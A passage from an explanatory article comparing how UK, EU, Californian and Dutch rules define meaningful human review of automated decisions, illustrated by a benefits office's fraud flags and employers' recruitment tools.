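The ICO says spot checks have the same weakness, because nobody looks at the decisions outside the sample. Under the fuller specification for the benefits office, caseworkers review the 400 most doubtful flags and a random 60 of the rest. The other 540 suspensions each month would be solely automated, however much the office learned from the 60. A British office could still work this way if it gave those 540 claimants the safeguards and, in most cases, kept health data out of the model. An office in the EU would probably need a law authorising the automated suspensions, because claimants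 have no contract with it and can hardly refuse consent freely when they need the money.

The draft could leave a gap. The ICO doesn't think a system makes a decision if it simply applies a rule that a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. MiDAS also ran on fixed rules, so an agency with a similar system might argue that the people who wrote the rules had made the decisions. But the ICO does treat an evaluation of personal information as a decision, and a finding that someone meant to cheat looks much more like an evaluation than a check on a card's type.

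The guidance is still a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO's *Technology* page lists the final version for winter 2026. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still describes it as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice should follow in 2027, according to Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), and courts will have to take the code into account. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

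### Employers who thought they had reviewers

On the same day as the draft guidance, the ICO published findings from its work with more than 30 employers who used automated recruitment tools. According to Arnold & Porter, the ICO concluded that many of the employers were probably making solely automated decisions, and that several didn't know or didn't acknowledge it. Many claimed to have human review, but it was often superficial or inconsistent, according to Reed Smith's *ICO’s AI code of practice on the horizon*.

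The hiring managers who studied the successful candidates but clicked through the low-scoring ones gave the first group human review and the second automated rejection. An employer who called the whole process human-led would have been right only about the people it hired. The people it rejected needed the protection of human review more, and they could not have known that nobody had read their answers.

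In a report of 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said that the "mere presence" of a person is not enough (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wants reviewers to have enough information and independence to reach an objective view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

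The committee's demand for independence is harder to meet than the ICO's criteria. An employer can train a reviewer and give them authority, but the reviewer may still defer to the AI. In the Spanish experiment, many participants abandoned their own correct judgements once they saw the AI's wrong assessment. The committee's report makes recommendations to the government and doesn't change the law.

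### The duty to find out

English public bodies also have an older duty, unrelated to computers, to ask the right question when making a decision and take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer it. Lord Diplock described this duty in a case about Tameside, near Manchester. In 1976 the education secretary ordered the council there to go ahead with a school reorganisation that a newly elected majority had dropped, and the House of Lords ruled against him.

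Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* applies this to councils that use AI. A council may struggle to defend a decision if it can't explain where an important input came from, or how relevant and reliable that input is. A caseworker who signs a suspension without knowing how the model dates wages could put the agency in that position, even if she had full authority to refuse.

The duty is limited, because the public body decides how much to investigate and a court will normally step in only if no reasonable body could have been satisfied with the inquiries it made. A court would therefore be unlikely to insist on a phone call in every case, but it might well object if an agency found somebody guilty of fraud from a quarterly wage total when it could easily have asked the employer for the weekly figures.

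Having a reviewer doesn't always relieve an organisation of its duty to investigate the system. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal considered facial recognition software whose matches officers checked before acting. The court called this check an important safeguard, but held that it didn't satisfy the force's duty under equality law to investigate whether the software was biased by race or sex. One of its reasons was that people also misidentify faces.

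### California's three-part test

California's privacy agency adopted rules in 2025 for technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. They cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. For a person's involvement to count, the person must:

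1. know how to interpret and use the output
2. review and analyse the output together with any other information relevant to the decision
3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use such technology for these decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part. They will have to notify people before using it, explain its use on request and, in many cases, let people opt out. A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The rules apply to companies above certain sizes and not to government agencies, so they wouldn't cover a benefits office.

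The second condition is the hardest to meet for a reviewer who sees only a score. A bank employee who understands what "high risk" means still fails if she never opens the loan application. But the rules don't specify how much analysis is enough, or require the reviewer to consider information the system hasn't used, so someone who rereads the same wage record the model used could pass.

An earlier draft would also have covered technology that was a key factor in a human's decision. The agency removed that wording, so whether the rules apply now depends much more on the quality of the human review.

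### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Its duties apply to systems used for these purposes even when a person makes every final decision.

Article 14 requires the developer to build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, and stop the system. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

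The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This should catch mistakes that one person makes through carelessness, but it will help less if the two faces being compared look alike to everybody.

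Awareness of automation bias may not help much by itself, since doctors with training in AI still did worse when ChatGPT's suggestions contained errors. The power to disregard an output is a requirement that is easier to verify, because an inspector can check whether there is an override button and whether a manager has to approve its use.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

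### What each regime requires

The table compares the four sets of rules that describe what a reviewer must be able to do. The EU GDPR column includes the authorities' 2018 guidelines, and the UK column is based on the draft guidance.

| | EU GDPR | UK GDPR | California | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competence | Competent to change the decision | Trained to understand the system's logic, limits and risks | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Competent, trained and aware of automation bias |
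| Information | All the relevant data | The data and factors behind the decision | The output and any other relevant information | Enough to interpret the output and notice malfunctions |
| Authority | To change the decision | To alter the decision, using discretion | To make or change the decision | To disregard, override or reverse the output |
| Timing | Before the decision, in the AP's view of the Uber case | Before the organisation applies the decision | As part of making the decision | While the system is in use |
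| Records | The degree and stage of human involvement, in the impact assessment | How the person was involved | None in the three-part test | Automatic logs, which users keep for at least six months |
| Proof that review changes outcomes | None | None, although the reviewer must be able to have an actual impact | None | None |

The last row means that a review step can pass every test and still make decisions worse. Well-trained caseworkers could read each file, have full authority and record their reasons, yet introduce more mistakes than they fix. All four regimes would rightly count their involvement as real, even though they are worse than the model at this job.

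A reasonable argument for leaving outcomes out of the definition is that the claimant needs to know her rights now. If involvement counted as real only when it improved decisions, nobody could say whether a particular suspension was automated until years of results were available. A regulator could still demand evidence of outcomes, as Green proposes, without making each claimant's rights depend on it.

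### The Dutch authority's checklist

The AP has produced the most detailed guidance on what makes intervention meaningful, and opened a consultation on a draft in March 2025. PPC Land reports that the AP expects reviewers to have real authority to overrule the algorithm and to use it when the case calls for it, rather than approve its output automatically.

The AP's tool groups the conditions for meaningful intervention under four headings: people, technology and design, process, and governance. The table lists example questions the benefits office could ask under each heading.

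| Heading | Questions for the benefits office |
| --- | --- |
| People | Do caseworkers know that the model dates wages by when the employer paid them? Can they dismiss a flag without worrying about their own performance rating? |
| Technology and design | Does the screen show the wage record, or only the flag? Does dismissing a flag take more clicks than confirming it? |
| Process | Does the review happen before payments stop? Do caseworkers have time to phone the claimant, and does anyone cut that time when a backlog builds up? |
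| Governance | Who checks that caseworkers are still reading the files? What happens if they report the same fault ten times? |

This is more useful to an office than a requirement for authority alone, because reviewers often have authority on paper that they can't use in practice. An inspector who read only their job descriptions would miss the problem. A caseworker might be free to dismiss any flag, but if she has to type a 200-word justification for each dismissal and finish 80 files by five o'clock, she will confirm most of the flags.

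The AP also expects reviewers to use their authority when warranted, which is closer to a test of results than what the other regimes require. To check whether reviewers do this, an office would need to know which flags were wrong, from audits or seeded cases.

### The temptation to add a nominal reviewer

The GDPR and California's rules apply their special protections only to decisions without meaningful human involvement, so an organisation can save money by pretending that people are meaningfully involved. Full reviews of the benefits office's 1,000 flags cost $30,000 a month, while one-minute reviews would cost $750. If nobody investigates, the office can say that people make all its decisions and avoid paying for the safeguards and for most of the review.

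The claimant can then be worse off than if the office had openly automated the decision. Under the UK rules, an openly automated suspension would entitle her to an explanation, a chance to give her side, and human intervention. If the office wrongly tells her that a caseworker made the decision, she may never ask for these safeguards.

Regulators and courts have responded mainly by looking at what reviewers actually do. The 2018 guidelines and the ICO's draft both exclude token gestures, and the Amsterdam judges expected Uber to produce evidence. After SCHUFA, Article 22 may also apply to a company that produces the score a nominal reviewer copies. The ICO was also sensible to examine employers' recruitment processes without waiting for a complaint, because rejected applicants rarely know enough to make one. In the Netherlands, nearly two in five residents didn't know they had a right to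 human intervention in automated decisions, according to an AP survey that PPC Land describes.

A legislature can also reduce the incentive to add a nominal reviewer. The oversight duties in Article 14 of the AI Act apply to a high-risk recruitment system whether or not a person clicks "approve", so employers gain nothing under that article by adding one.

Permitting more automation could also reduce the temptation to disguise it. A British employer that can lawfully reject applicants by machine, provided it offers the safeguards, has less reason to present the decision as a hiring manager's. The European Commission proposed a change in a similar direction in November 2025. As PPC Land explains, it would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions for automated decisions, which a company could meet even if a human was available to decide. Critics could fairly reply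 that this removes the pretence by giving up part of the protection. Much would depend on whether people could get a real review when they asked for one.

A legislature could instead give everyone who faces an important decision the same right to an explanation and an appeal, whether a person or a machine made it. The benefits office would then have to pay for appeals even if it had a reviewer spend a minute on each case. This would cost more where human decisions currently carry no such right, but it would also help the claimant whose caseworker read the whole file and still got the dates wrong.
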